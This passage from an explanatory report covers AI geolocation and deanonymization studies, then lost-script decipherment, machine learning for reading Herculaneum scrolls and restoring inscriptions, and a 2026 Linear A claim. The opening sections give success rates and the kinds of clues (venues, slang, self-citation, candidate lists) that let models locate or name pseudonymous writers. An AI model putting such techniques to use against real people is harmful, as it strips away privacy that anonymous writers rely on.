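Anthropic ran a similar test on text, using GeoText, a public collection of Twitter posts from 2010. The posts include coordinates, which the models did not see, and code names in place of users' real names. Anthropic selected 1,697 users who had each sent many of their posts from one small area, and treated the centre of that area as the user's home. Each model read one week of a user's posts and could search the web.

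The median error was 20.1 kilometres for Mythos Preview, 20.9 for Mythos 5 and 21.7 for Opus 5. The weaker models did only slightly worse, with Kimi K3 at 26.4 and Sonnet 5 at 31.3. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave an error of 727 kilometres. An error of 20 kilometres is usually small enough to identify a metropolitan area but not a neighbourhood.

At least one of six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic examined what had given them away:

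- 95 users had mentioned things like a university hall, a named venue or a street.
- 17 had revealed their location indirectly, through slang, local radio and television, transit lines or sports teams.
- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, in which a model identified the metropolitan area, answered with its centre, and the user happened to live nearby.

Without the lucky guesses, the share falls to 6.6%. Any single model would have found fewer users, because the count includes a user if any of the six models succeeded. However, Anthropic restricted what the models could search for and thinks they would do better without those limits. More searching did not always help. After reading a memorial post, two models looked up family records, but their guesses were still about 90 kilometres from the user's home.

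Since GeoText has been public for 16 years, the models might have memorised it during training. To test this, Anthropic gave them only the code names of 185 users and asked where each user lived. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 kilometres, worse than the 677 kilometres from always guessing New York. A monitor also blocked any web search that contained a code name or a passage copied from a user's posts.

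The test makes it unlikely that the models had memorised a list of users and their homes. It could not show whether a model recognised the wording of a post, because the models saw no posts in that part of the experiment. Testing with new material is a stronger check. Anthropic repeated its photograph test with pictures from after the models' training data ended and found a similar pattern of results. Li and colleagues used 220 of their own unpublished photographs. Mao and colleagues worried that models might remember televised championship rounds, so they added 80 locations they chose themselves, and 19 of the 23 models did better on those.

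### From anonymous writing to a name

People and AI systems can also combine small clues to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Anthropic tested AI models on this task using 200 simulated collections of messages from fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Mythos Preview did best. Kimi K3 was about as good on the easy and medium cases, but fell behind when the fictional users were more careful. A typical collection contained 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its analysis in about 11 minutes. An AI model wrote the messages, and Anthropic admits that they contain repetitive, unnatural phrasing, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting their success with real people.

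In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed the names and links, then asked AI agents with web access to identify the users. The agents named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Of the names they gave, 90% were right.

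As Lermen and colleagues point out, these people were easier to identify than most because they had made no effort to hide. They also all had a public profile to find. If only one account in ten had such a profile, and the agents still found two thirds of those and gave a wrong name for 7.4% of all accounts, as in the test, about half of the names they gave would be wrong.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, also removed the web search. They gave models one piece of writing and asked who wrote it, without providing a list of candidates or samples of anyone's style. Their main test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

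The reviews and the reviewers' identities had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But its training data probably included other work by many of the reviewers, and it succeeded mainly with authors it was already familiar with. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the names of some authors and asked it to rate how familiar they were, and these ratings predicted its later results. It identified 92% of the stories by authors it had rated as well known, and fewer than 2% of the texts by those it had rated as unknown.

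Some texts contain obvious clues to who wrote them. Among 1,559 published reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of those who had not. Subject matter also helps to identify a writer. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 details of 34 recent papers on language technology and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the same problem. It named one of the actual authors for 12% of the papers when given only five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who had written it, it named one for 76%. The rest of the text evidently contained further clues, possibly including writing style, finer details of the subject and references to earlier work.

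A list of candidates also helps. Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76% when it was given 3,672 names from the conference's public list of reviewers. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. Choosing among 3,672 equally likely people takes 11.8 bits of information, compared with 33 to pick one person from the whole world.

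Fable 5.2's confidence also helped indicate when it was right. In the tests on public writing, it was right 87% of the time when it put its chance of being right at 25% or more. The models' explanations were more reliable than those for the GeoGuessr scenes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with access to web search, checked 5,414 factual claims from its own explanations and those of three other models, and found support for 96%. This suggests that most of the claims were true, but it doesn't show that the models relied on them.

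The same limits appeared on Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent comments, and 69% when the user had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It named the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums to improve their models' coding. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them. Rewriting a text with AI only partly disguises who wrote it, because the content still offers clues.

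## How are lost scripts deciphered from a small number of texts?

Decipherment means working out how an unknown script records a language, so that people can read its texts. The task resembles solving a substitution cipher, except that the scribes weren't trying to hide anything. A codebreaker usually knows which language a message is in, but the decipherer of a lost script may not.

### Three situations

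In 1975 Ignace Gelb and Robert Whiting classified decipherments by what the decipherer knows at the start. *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) applies this classification to the scripts of ancient Crete and Cyprus.

| What is unknown | Example | How a reader can test a guess |
|---|---|---|
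| The script | Ugaritic | See whether the signs spell words of the language |
| The language | Etruscan | Pronounce the words and compare them with other languages |
| Both | The Phaistos Disc, a stamped clay disc from Crete | Use evidence outside the text, such as pictures or the place where it was found |

If only the script is unknown, a short text can be enough in theory. A script with 87 syllable signs has 87! ways to match signs with sounds, which is 440 bits of uncertainty. If each sign supplies 3 bits of redundancy, the unicity distance, which is the length of text needed to single out one match, is about 150 signs.

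That calculation fails when the language is also unknown, because redundancy helps only a reader who knows the language's patterns. A reader who doesn't can still see that certain signs often occur together. But swapping the sounds assigned to two signs leaves those patterns unchanged, so the reader can't tell from the text alone which assignment is right.

What is known about a script and its language can change during decipherment. When Michael Ventris began working on Linear B, both the script and the language were unknown. The language turned out to be Greek.

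### Sorting words without reading them

Linear B is a script found on clay tablets from Crete and mainland Greece, dating from about 1400 to 1190 BCE. The archaeologist Arthur Evans began finding the first large group at Knossos in Crete in 1900. The tablets were palace accounts, with numerals, small pictures of people, animals and goods, and strokes separating the words. Readers could therefore tell that a tablet listed women or chariots, for example, without being able to pronounce a word.

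The number of signs in Linear B indicated what kind of script it was. According to Braović and colleagues, alphabets have at most 36 signs and pure syllabaries between 40 and 90, while scripts with signs for whole words have hundreds or thousands. Linear B has about 87 signs apart from its pictures and numerals, so each probably stood for a syllable. Counting them was difficult because scribes wrote the same sign in different ways. The American scholar Emmett Bennett worked out which shapes were variants and which were separate signs.

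In the 1940s Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, looked for grammar without assuming what the signs sounded like or which language they recorded. She found sets of words that began the same way but had different endings. The table shows three such sets, with the sounds Ventris later found.

| First form | Second form | Third form |
|---|---|---|
| a-mi-ni-si-ja | a-mi-ni-si-jo | a-mi-ni-so |
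| ko-no-si-ja | ko-no-si-jo | ko-no-so |
| pa-i-ti-ja | pa-i-ti-jo | pa-i-to |

Kober reasoned that the unchanging part of each word ended in a consonant and that the ending began with a vowel, so a single sign had to represent both. In the second row, si and so must therefore share a consonant but have different vowels, as must ti and to in the third row. Since si and ti come before the same endings, they probably share a vowel. By 1948, two years before her death, Kober had arranged ten signs in this way without knowing how any of them sounded.

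### Ventris's grid

Ventris, a British architect, extended the arrangement into a grid where signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel. He filled it in using more sets of related words, pairs of masculine and feminine forms, and words that scribes had spelled in two ways. A sign that often began words but rarely appeared inside them was probably a plain vowel, because a vowel inside a word was usually written as part of a syllable sign.

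The grid removed much of the uncertainty before Ventris knew any sounds. A complete grid for Linear B has 13 rows, including one for plain vowels, and 5 columns, or 65 places. Matching 65 signs with 65 sounds involves 302 bits of uncertainty. Once every sign is in the right row and column, the sounds of the rows and columns can be assigned in 13! × 5! ways, which leaves 39 bits. Ventris's actual grid had gaps and errors, so it removed less uncertainty than this.

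To find the sounds, he guessed that some of Kober's sets were names of Cretan towns. He took a common initial sign to be the vowel a. Two other signs looked like na and ti in the Cypriot syllabary, a later script that scholars could already read. He could then use the grid to find ni, the sign with the consonant of na and the vowel of ti. One word now read a-?-ni-?, which suggested Amnisos, the port of Knossos, so he read the missing signs as mi and so. Another word ended in so. According to the grid, its first two signs had the same vowel as so, and the second had the same consonant as ni. He therefore read the word as ?o-no-so, or Knossos. He then identified the names of Tylissos and Phaistos.

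Each name supplied new sounds, which scholars could use the grid to apply to signs in other words. Some of those words looked like Greek. The word beside the totals became to-so, like Greek *tosos*, "so much", and two words that scholars already thought meant "boy" and "girl" became ko-wo and ko-wa, which resemble early Greek forms.

Ventris had expected a language related to Etruscan. When he suggested Greek to colleagues in June 1952, he called the idea "a frivolous digression", so his expectations can't explain why Greek words appeared. Kober had been slightly wrong about her sets, which were mostly town names and the adjectives formed from them, such as "of Knossos", but her reasoning about which signs shared a sound still held.

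### The tripod tablet

Ventris and John Chadwick, a Cambridge philologist who had been a wartime codebreaker, then had to explain why the spelling fitted Greek so loosely. The script doesn't distinguish l from r, and it omits many consonants at the ends of syllables, so pa-te can be *pater*, "father", or *pantes*, "all". Sceptics argued that such flexible rules would let a determined reader find Greek almost anywhere.

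A tablet from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, resolved much of this objection. The archaeologist Carl Blegen excavated it in 1952 but didn't clean and study it until the following spring, and Ventris had worked out his sound values without it. When Blegen applied those values to the tablet, the words they spelled matched its drawings of vessels.

| Word on the tablet | Meaning | Drawing beside it |
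|---|---|---|
| ti-ri-po-de | Two tripods | A tripod, with the number 2 |
| qe-to-ro-we | Four-handled | A vessel with four handles |
| ti-ri-jo-we | Three-handled | A vessel with three handles |
| a-no-we | Without handles | A vessel without handles |

The drawings showed what the words should mean, so the readers had little freedom to adjust the translation. If the sounds had been wrong and each sign could have had any of 60 values, four signs would have spelled ti-ri-po-de by chance about once in 13 million cases. Even if 1,000 other words or spellings were also acceptable, the chance would be about one in 13,000, and the words for the handles would still need explaining.

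### A guessed language and a bilingual stone

Scholars deciphered Ugaritic quickly. In 1929 French archaeologists at Ras Shamra, on the Syrian coast, found clay tablets in an unknown script with 30 signs, few enough for an alphabet. Charles Virolleaud soon published the texts, and within about a year of the discovery Hans Bauer, a German scholar of Semitic languages, had identified many of the letters.

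Bauer guessed from the location that the language was Semitic, like Hebrew and Phoenician. In those languages, only a few consonants serve as prefixes, suffixes and one-letter words. Signs that appeared in all three roles therefore had only a few possible values. He then looked for likely words such as *bn*, "son", much as a codebreaker uses a crib. He got several letters wrong, but Édouard Dhorme and Virolleaud corrected them, and by the end of 1930 scholars could read the tablets. The language was new to them, but they could work out much of its vocabulary and grammar from related languages.

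Scholars couldn't read Egyptian hieroglyphs until more than 20 years after the Rosetta Stone was discovered in 1799, even though the stone carries the same decree in Greek, hieroglyphs and demotic, an everyday Egyptian script. Jean-François Champollion counted 1,419 hieroglyphic signs but only 486 Greek words, so the signs couldn't each stand for a word. There were also too many different signs for an alphabet. The script mixes signs for sounds, signs for words and signs that indicate a word's general meaning.

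Royal names were a useful starting point because they sound similar in different languages and Egyptian scribes enclosed them in ovals. Champollion compared Ptolemy's name on the Rosetta Stone with Cleopatra's on an obelisk. The signs for p, o and l appeared in both names where the spelling required them. He could then read other names, but to understand ordinary words he needed Coptic, the latest form of Egyptian, which Christians in Egypt wrote in a mostly Greek alphabet. One king's name began with a picture of the sun and ended with two signs for s. The Coptic word for sun is *re*, which suggested the name Ramesses.

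### How much text a proof requires

In *Archaeological Decipherment* (1974), Elizabeth Barber argued that one can calculate how much text is needed to prove a decipherment of a given kind of script. With less text, nobody can prove or disprove a proposed solution. Barber restated the argument in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023) and concluded that the surviving Linear A text is barely sufficient if its language is related to a known one, and insufficient if it isn't.

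Linear A is an older Cretan script from about 1750 to 1450 BCE. Braović and colleagues count 1,370 documents with about 7,400 signs, or roughly five signs per document. The average word has 3.3 signs, so a typical document holds fewer than two words. Several times as many signs survive in Linear B.

Linear A has 97 signs, and 64 of them reappear in Linear B with slight changes, so scholars can give many of them probable sounds. *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* (Hammer, 2025) quotes the linguist Francesco Perono Cacciafoco as saying that the resulting text is gibberish when read as Greek. One reader of Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026) objects to calling the script undeciphered, because it is mainly the language that people don't understand.

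If Linear A recorded a well-known language in ordinary sentences, its 7,400 signs would far exceed the unicity distance, which would be under 200 signs on the assumptions used earlier. Barber's threshold is much higher because the language and its grammar also have to be worked out. She points out that Linear A shows almost no inflection, so it has few of the related forms that Kober used in Linear B. A Semitic language would be especially hard to recognise because its consonants carry a word's basic meaning while its vowels often carry grammar, and each sign would combine a piece of both.

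Scholars have linked Linear A to Hittite, Sanskrit, Greek, Basque and many other languages. Barber thinks the lack of inflection makes an Indo-European language unlikely. But Braović and colleagues cite a 2002 judgement that the best-supported candidates are Semitic and Lycian, an Indo-European language. Any new solution, including one proposed in 2026, has to overcome the same shortage of text.

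The Phaistos Disc is a more extreme case, with 241 impressions of 45 different signs. Many people have announced solutions, and Barber's favourite is that the text is a double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur.

### The Indus script

The Indus script appears on thousands of small objects, mainly stone seals, from Bronze Age cities in what are now Pakistan and India. Two specialists, Iravatham Mahadevan and Asko Parpola, each listed about 400 signs, which suggests that the script mixes signs for words with signs for sounds. The inscriptions average about five signs, too few to show much grammar.

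The anthropologist Marc Zender, quoted on Language Log, lists five conditions for a decipherment: knowing the type of script, having enough text, knowing or reconstructing the language, understanding the culture, and having a decisive clue such as a bilingual inscription. Researchers studying the Indus script have no bilingual text and no rulers' names to look for. Many think the language was an ancestor of Tamil and its relatives, while others argue for Sanskrit. In a 2004 paper, Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel questioned whether the signs recorded a language at all.

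Hammer describes how Parpola tried to read the Indus signs as rebuses, pictures that stand for the sound of a word. A common sign looks like a fish. The Tamil word for fish, *min*, also means "star", so Parpola read the fish as a star. He took a fish with a line down the middle to mean "green star", the planet Mercury, because an old Tamil word for "half" also means "green". Mahadevan instead thought the fish was a sea nymph.

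Rebuses were common in early writing, so the method is reasonable, but it gives the solver a lot of freedom. If each picture could show three things, and the name of each thing had three possible meanings, an inscription of five signs would have 9⁵, or 59,049, readings in a single language. Another researcher reads the seals as notices of astronomical events, and another as shipping instructions. In 2025 the chief minister of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars for a proven solution, but a proof would probably need a long or bilingual text, and none has been found.

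### The dispute over Linear Elamite

Linear Elamite was used in southern Iran between about 2300 and 1880 BCE. In 2022, Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues announced in *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* that they had nearly deciphered the script from only 40 inscriptions. Scholars already knew some of the Elamite language from texts in cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of Mesopotamia.

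Names again provided the first sounds. In 1905 Ferdinand Bork matched repeated signs on a stone from the city of Susa with the names of a king and a god in the cuneiform text beside them. Progress then slowed, and scholars had correctly identified only 12 signs before 2018, by Desset and colleagues' count. That year Desset published the inscriptions on eight silver beakers. One group of four signs began with ši, which Bork had identified, and ended with the same sign twice. This pattern fitted the name of Šilhaha, a ruler of about 1950 BCE, if the signs were read ši-l-ha-ha. Other names followed, and then whole phrases that also occur in cuneiform inscriptions, such as "may the rebellion be suppressed".

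The team assigned sounds to 72 signs, which make up 96.3% of the 1,890 sign occurrences they counted. A school tablet from Susa, published in 1935, supports these values. With them, one of its rows reads m, me, mu₂, mu, ma, mi, as if a teacher were setting out the syllables that begin with m. The team used the tablet to find the value mu₂, so that sign doesn't count as evidence. But only about one in 12 of their signs begins with m, so if the values were wrong, the chance that the other four syllables would all begin with m is about one in 20,000. This evidence is weaker than that of the tripod tablet, because the team could have consulted the school tablet while working on the other signs.

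Critics object to several parts of this work:

- **The number of readable signs.** The linguist Michael Mäder told Ewert (2022), in *Mysterious ancient script finally deciphered?*, that only 15 signs had known pronunciations, with plausible suggestions for another 19.
- **Signs for whole words.** Desset and colleagues found none and regard the script as purely phonetic. Mäder puts the phonetic share at 70%, and the Oxford scholar Jacob Dahl also expects some word signs.
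- **The origin of the objects.** The eight beakers belong to private collections, and no archaeologist recorded their excavation.
- **The link to an older script.** Desset and colleagues think that Linear Elamite developed from Proto-Elamite, which was in use more than 500 years earlier. Dahl, in *Proto-Elamite and Linear Elamite, a Misunderstood Relationship?*, argues that later scribes simply copied shapes from old tablets they had found.

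The last objection hardly affects the proposed sounds, since scribes could have given borrowed shapes any values they liked. The disagreement about word signs is also smaller than it looks. Besides the 72 signs with proposed sounds, 37 remain unread, and 33 of those occur only once. The team admits that some of the 37 could be word signs. If all of them were, 66% of the different signs would be phonetic, which is close to Mäder's figure if he was counting different signs, but the 37 would still make up less than 4% of the text.

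The doubts about origin matter more. By the team's own list, 17 of the 40 inscriptions, containing about 70% of the signs, did not come from regular excavations. Tests on some of the beakers found ancient alloys and gradual corrosion rather than signs of modern manufacture. Desset also argues that no forger could have written so much coherent text in a script that nobody could read. The team excluded another vessel as a probable fake because its inscription was meaningless. Excluding it may well be right, but leaving out a text that the proposed sounds don't fit also makes the solution look more successful. Dahl suspects forgery in the inscriptions from Konar Sandal, in south-eastern Iran, but ScienceAlert notes that these contain only 28 signs and were not central to the decipherment.

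Smithsonian Magazine's *Have Scholars Finally Deciphered a Mysterious Ancient Script?* reports the views of three specialists outside the team. Manfred Krebernik found the case "mostly convincing", Matthew Stolper called it coherent and plausible, and Piotr Steinkeller was "quite convinced". The matching names and phrases make it likely that most of the common signs have been read correctly, but the reading of a sign that occurs once or twice could easily be wrong.

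Even if the sound values are correct, scholars can't fully read the texts, because Elamite has no known relatives. Gianni Marchesi, one of the decipherers, writes in *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing and a Curious Way of Doing Journalism* that the remaining difficulty is the grammar and vocabulary. Desset told Hammer that he could sound out 1,810 of 1,863 signs but understood only a few words.

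In 2026 the team published *Linear Elamite Texts from Susa*, the first of three volumes that will let other scholars check the reading of each text. By April 2026, Desset was working with 45 inscriptions, according to a France 24 report in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026). A newly excavated text with a cuneiform version beside it would be the best test of the sounds proposed in 2022.

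## What does machine learning add to reading ancient texts?

Machine learning has helped most with ancient texts in languages that scholars already know, by making damaged writing visible and filling in missing parts. It has done much less for texts in languages that scholars don't understand. They can pronounce much of Linear A and Linear Elamite, for example, without knowing what it means.

### Ink inside a closed scroll

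The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE carbonised the library of a villa at Herculaneum, near Naples. Unrolling the scrolls can destroy them, and hundreds remain closed. X-rays can pass through a closed scroll, but the scribes' carbon ink absorbs them almost exactly as the carbonised papyrus does, according to *Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting* (2025). Neural networks can sometimes still find the ink from its slight effect on the papyrus's surface texture.

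Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, describe how an open research contest called the Vesuvius Challenge read a scroll known as PHerc. 1667:

1. A particle accelerator in Grenoble supplied X-rays for a 3D scan with a resolution of 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre.
2. Software traced the rolled-up sheet through the scan and flattened it into an image. People corrected the trace where it had jumped from one layer to another.
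3. A neural network marked the places that probably had ink.
4. Nine papyrologists, specialists in ancient papyri, read the result.

The network first had to learn what ink looks like in a scan. The researchers used fragments of scrolls that people had broken open long ago, because infrared photographs show their writing clearly. They matched each photograph to a scan of the same fragment and trained the network to predict the ink from the scan. The network then found a few traces of ink in the closed scroll. An expert picked out the convincing ones, and the researchers added them to the training data. They repeated this process for five rounds.

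In June 2026, the team announced that it had read all that survives of PHerc. 1667. The remnant is 8 centimetres high, compared with 19 to 24 for a full scroll, and earlier attempts to open it had removed the outer layers. It contains the lower parts of 22 columns of a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic. About 4% of the written surface has traces of ink that nobody can read reliably. In another closed scroll, the team found the title of Book 8 of *On Gods*, by the philosopher Philodemus. Until then, scholars had identified only the first book with confidence.

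A network trained on Greek text might turn a faint mark into a plausible word. To prevent this, Angelotti and colleagues never trained theirs on letters or words, and they gave it patches of the surface only 0.6 millimetres wide, too small to contain a word. The papyrologists accepted a letter only if it kept its shape when the team repeated the process and they agreed on it, either independently or by consensus. A third scroll provided a physical check, because its ink is visible in the new scan without a network and matches the text that contestants recovered in 2023 from an older scan.

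The later rounds of training used the network's own output, selected by a person, so they could have reinforced mistaken strokes. The researchers tested successive versions of the network on a column kept out of the training data. More text became visible each time, but they had no known text to compare it with.

A dispute over two letters shows how cautious the readers were. In 2026 several contest teams found the same eight Greek letters, *todiauto*, in the scroll PHerc. 306B. The next traces could have been *m*, *n* or *ai*, which look similar in ancient handwriting. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026) report in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* that the papyrologists could not agree for almost a month, until a clearer image revealed the middle stroke of an *a*. The letters then fitted a phrase meaning "that which is in itself desirable", which also occurs in Aristotle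 and has a close parallel in Philodemus. Four letters of its last word are still uncertain, so that part of the reading depends more on the parallels than on the ink.

### Filling gaps in a known language

When part of a papyrus or stone no longer exists, scholars restore the missing letters from the surrounding text and from similar passages elsewhere, because no scan can recover them. Ten missing Greek letters could be any of 24¹⁰ sequences, which is 46 bits of uncertainty. A list of 20 suggestions that includes the right one reduces this to 4.3 bits.

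Google DeepMind's Ithaca produces such lists for Greek inscriptions. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022), in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, trained it on a collection of 78,608 inscriptions, keeping some back for testing. They hid one to ten characters of undamaged text and asked Ithaca and two historians to restore them. The historians, who could search the training texts for parallels, restored 25% of their gaps correctly. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62% of the time, and the historians reached 72% when they could see its 20 best suggestions. Those 20 included the right answer for 78% of the gaps in the full test, so the historians were evidently good at recognising it. The human scores are rough, however, because only two historians took part.

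Ithaca also estimates when and where an inscription was made. Historians disagree about the dates of some Athenian decrees, partly because they disagree about whether the shape of the letter sigma is a reliable guide to date. Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees from the training data and asked the model to date them. Its estimates averaged 421 BCE and were about 5 years from the dates proposed in recent studies, while the traditional dates are 27 years from them. The model worked from transcriptions, which don't record the shape of a sigma, so its estimates don't depend on the disputed letter, though they do depend on the dates historians have given to other inscriptions.

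Aeneas, a successor for Latin, was trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions and also searches for similar texts that a historian can consult. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that the model's 20 best suggestions included the right one for 73% of gaps of up to ten characters, and for 58% when the gap's length was not given. In a study with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions, they did best when they had both the similar texts and the model's predictions.

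These scores depend heavily on how familiar the test material is. Later researchers have run Ithaca on other texts, again with gaps of up to ten characters:

| Test material | Right answer among Ithaca's 20 suggestions |
|---|---|
| Ithaca's own test inscriptions | 78.3% |
| The same test inscriptions, with gaps chosen by other researchers | 74.9% |
| Six documents edited after Ithaca's training | 60.7% |
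| 1,482 inscriptions that share no run of 25 letters with the collection Ithaca learned from | 43.0% |

The tests also differ in other ways, such as how badly damaged the texts are. But the last row is informative because inscriptions are full of stock phrases. Excluding every text that shares a long run of letters with the collection removes many of those phrases, and with them much of the redundancy that makes gaps predictable.

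The second and third rows come from Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*. Their model's first suggestion was right for 74.5% of gaps in Ithaca's test inscriptions, compared with 63.0% for Ithaca and 64.0% for the Greek version of Aeneas. To measure how much general knowledge of Greek contributed, they trained one version on hundreds of millions of words of other Greek, mostly books, and then on inscriptions and papyri. They trained another on the inscriptions and papyri alone. On the six recently edited documents, the first version restored 62.6% of the gaps and the second 44.6%. On a broader set of inscriptions, the difference was only 8 percentage points. General knowledge of Greek seems to have mattered more for the new texts, although six documents are a small sample.

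Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also point out that if a model was trained on a historian's restoration of a damaged text, its suggestion for the same gap isn't independent of the historian's. Ithaca's training data included such restorations, because its developers wanted as much text as possible. Stoicheia therefore comes in ten versions, each trained without a different tenth of the documents, so that a scholar can choose one that wasn't trained on the text in question.

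In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests made restoring missing text look too easy. About 69% of the gaps in their labelled test data are only one to three characters long, and experts can usually fill those unaided. On everyday documents on papyrus, their model's first suggestion was right 60% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters. When they extended the range to 20 characters and gave every length equal weight, the score fell to 43%, and to 33% if the model wasn't told the length. On literary papyri it was 17.5%, even when the model was told the length. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 15% on a sample of everyday papyri where theirs scored 45%, but they didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

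They also report that experts judged the model's restorations at least as good as human ones in 77% of cases, but the experts saw only the cases where the model disagreed with the published restoration. The model agreed with it 63% of the time, and the researchers counted every agreement as a success. In the other 37% of cases, the experts rated the model's version at least as good 37% of the time, which brings the total to 77%. Agreement with an editor is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the model and the editor may have followed the same parallels and the original text is lost.

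Still, when the model's version disagreed with the editor's, the experts preferred the model's 16% of the time. The model's suggestions also helped people notice clues they had missed. The issuer's name is missing from one part of a tax receipt, but he signed it Germanos further down. Three of the four experts who worked without the model failed to restore the name, while both experts who had its suggestions succeeded.

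McGovern and colleagues tried the model on a gap in PHerc. 1667, the scroll read in June. With its first suggestion, the sentence meant that people are "by nature diverse". Its second matched one of the editors' proposals, "to do as is in our nature". The editors had also noted that an earlier word outside the gap, read as *ta*, could be *to*. When the researchers changed that one letter, the model's answer changed to the editors' proposal, which is also more grammatical.

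### Programs that match words to a known language

A program for filling gaps learns from thousands of texts that people can already read, but an undeciphered script has no such examples. In Long Now Foundation's *The Codes AI Can't Crack*, Yannis Assael, who co-led the work on Ithaca and Aeneas, describes decipherment as a matching problem, which doesn't suit neural networks that need a lot of data. Researchers have written programs that make up for the shortage of text with assumptions about how related languages differ.

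Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010), in *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, gave a program Ugaritic words and a separate body of Hebrew text, with no translations. They assumed that each Ugaritic letter corresponds to the same one or few Hebrew letters in every word, and that words consist of stems, prefixes and suffixes that match across the two languages. A guess about one letter helps identify matching words, and those words help identify other letters, so the program kept revising both. It matched 29 of the 30 letters correctly and found the right Hebrew relative for 60% of the words that have one.

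Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019) extended the approach to Linear B in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*. Their neural network learned to turn a word in the lost language into a related word in the known one, character by character and in roughly the same order. A second step matched the two vocabularies as a whole. It gave each possible pair of words a score, which was low if the network could easily turn one into the other, and looked for the set of pairs with the lowest total. It also limited how often a word could be used, because otherwise a few Greek words might match everything. The program found the right Greek word for 67.3% of the Linear B words that have a Greek relative, and improved the Ugaritic result by 5.5 percentage points.

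Both scripts had been deciphered decades earlier, so the researchers could check the answers while developing their methods. They also specified which language to compare with each script, information that Ventris did not have. Picking one language from a list of 100 takes fewer than seven bits, but without that choice the programs would have had no vocabulary to match.

*Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for deciphering lost languages whose relatives are unknown, even when the texts have no spaces between words. The program uses the way sounds are made in the mouth to decide which changes are likely, so that a *p* can more easily become a *b* than a *k*. The researchers measured how well each lost language matched several known ones, and the best matches for Gothic and Ugaritic were their correct relatives.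 For Iberian, an ancient language of Spain that scholars can pronounce but not understand, they found no strong evidence of a link with Basque, which agrees with the prevailing view among specialists. A program like this can reject a proposed relative, but it can't find one that isn't among the languages it is given to compare.

### The 2026 claim about Linear A

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, claimed to have deciphered Linear A. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), whose author knows him socially, reports that he believes the script records an extinct Semitic language from which Hebrew descended. He proposes readings for 40 signs, including 13 whose sounds were unknown, and English translations of 408 words.

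Di Mino's main argument concerns a formula that recurs in inscriptions from Cretan sanctuaries. Its first word includes a sign of unknown sound followed by *wa* and *ja*. He read the unknown sign as *na*, which gave him the consonants n-w-y, a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He then interpreted the formula as a prayer to a goddess.

The AI had a limited role in this. Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write programs that searched and cross-referenced the known inscriptions. This let him test ideas much faster than by hand, but according to AI Clambake, the central insight was his.

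One well-fitting word is weak evidence, because the sign's sound was not fixed in advance. Hebrew also has roots ending in w-y that mean "hope", "desire" and "command", and any of these would suit a prayer. The reading *na* would be more convincing if it also produced sensible words everywhere else the sign occurs. If the language is an ancestor of Hebrew, its sounds should also correspond regularly to Hebrew sounds across all 408 words, a regularity the decipherment programs rely on. Di Mino also proposes sounds for five unread signs of Linear B. These proposals should be easier to test, because the language of Linear B is Greek.

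Di Mino isn't the first to propose a Semitic language. Cyrus Gordon did so in 1957 but didn't persuade many specialists, and Elizabeth Barber's argument about the shortage of text applies to any new attempt. In *Cracking the code*, written after the announcement, Adkins (2026) argues that every successful decipherment has needed either a bilingual text or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither. This objection doesn't refute Di Mino, since he claims to have found a related language, but he does have to prove that the two are related.

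In June, linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work, and Di Mino had a nine-page draft that he might develop for a journal. The reviewers do not appear to have published a verdict since. In a December 2026 report for the website Arkeonews on a new study of the Phaistos Disc, Altuntaş still described the language of the Minoans, who wrote Linear A, as lost.

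## Why have intelligence agencies drawn false conclusions from fragments?

Governments sometimes act on an intelligence judgement within days and may never be able to check it, whereas scholars can wait for a longer text before settling a doubtful reading of Linear A. Official inquiries and independent scientists have since examined five such intelligence judgements, and each was wrong or remains unconfirmed.

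### A soil sample from Khartoum

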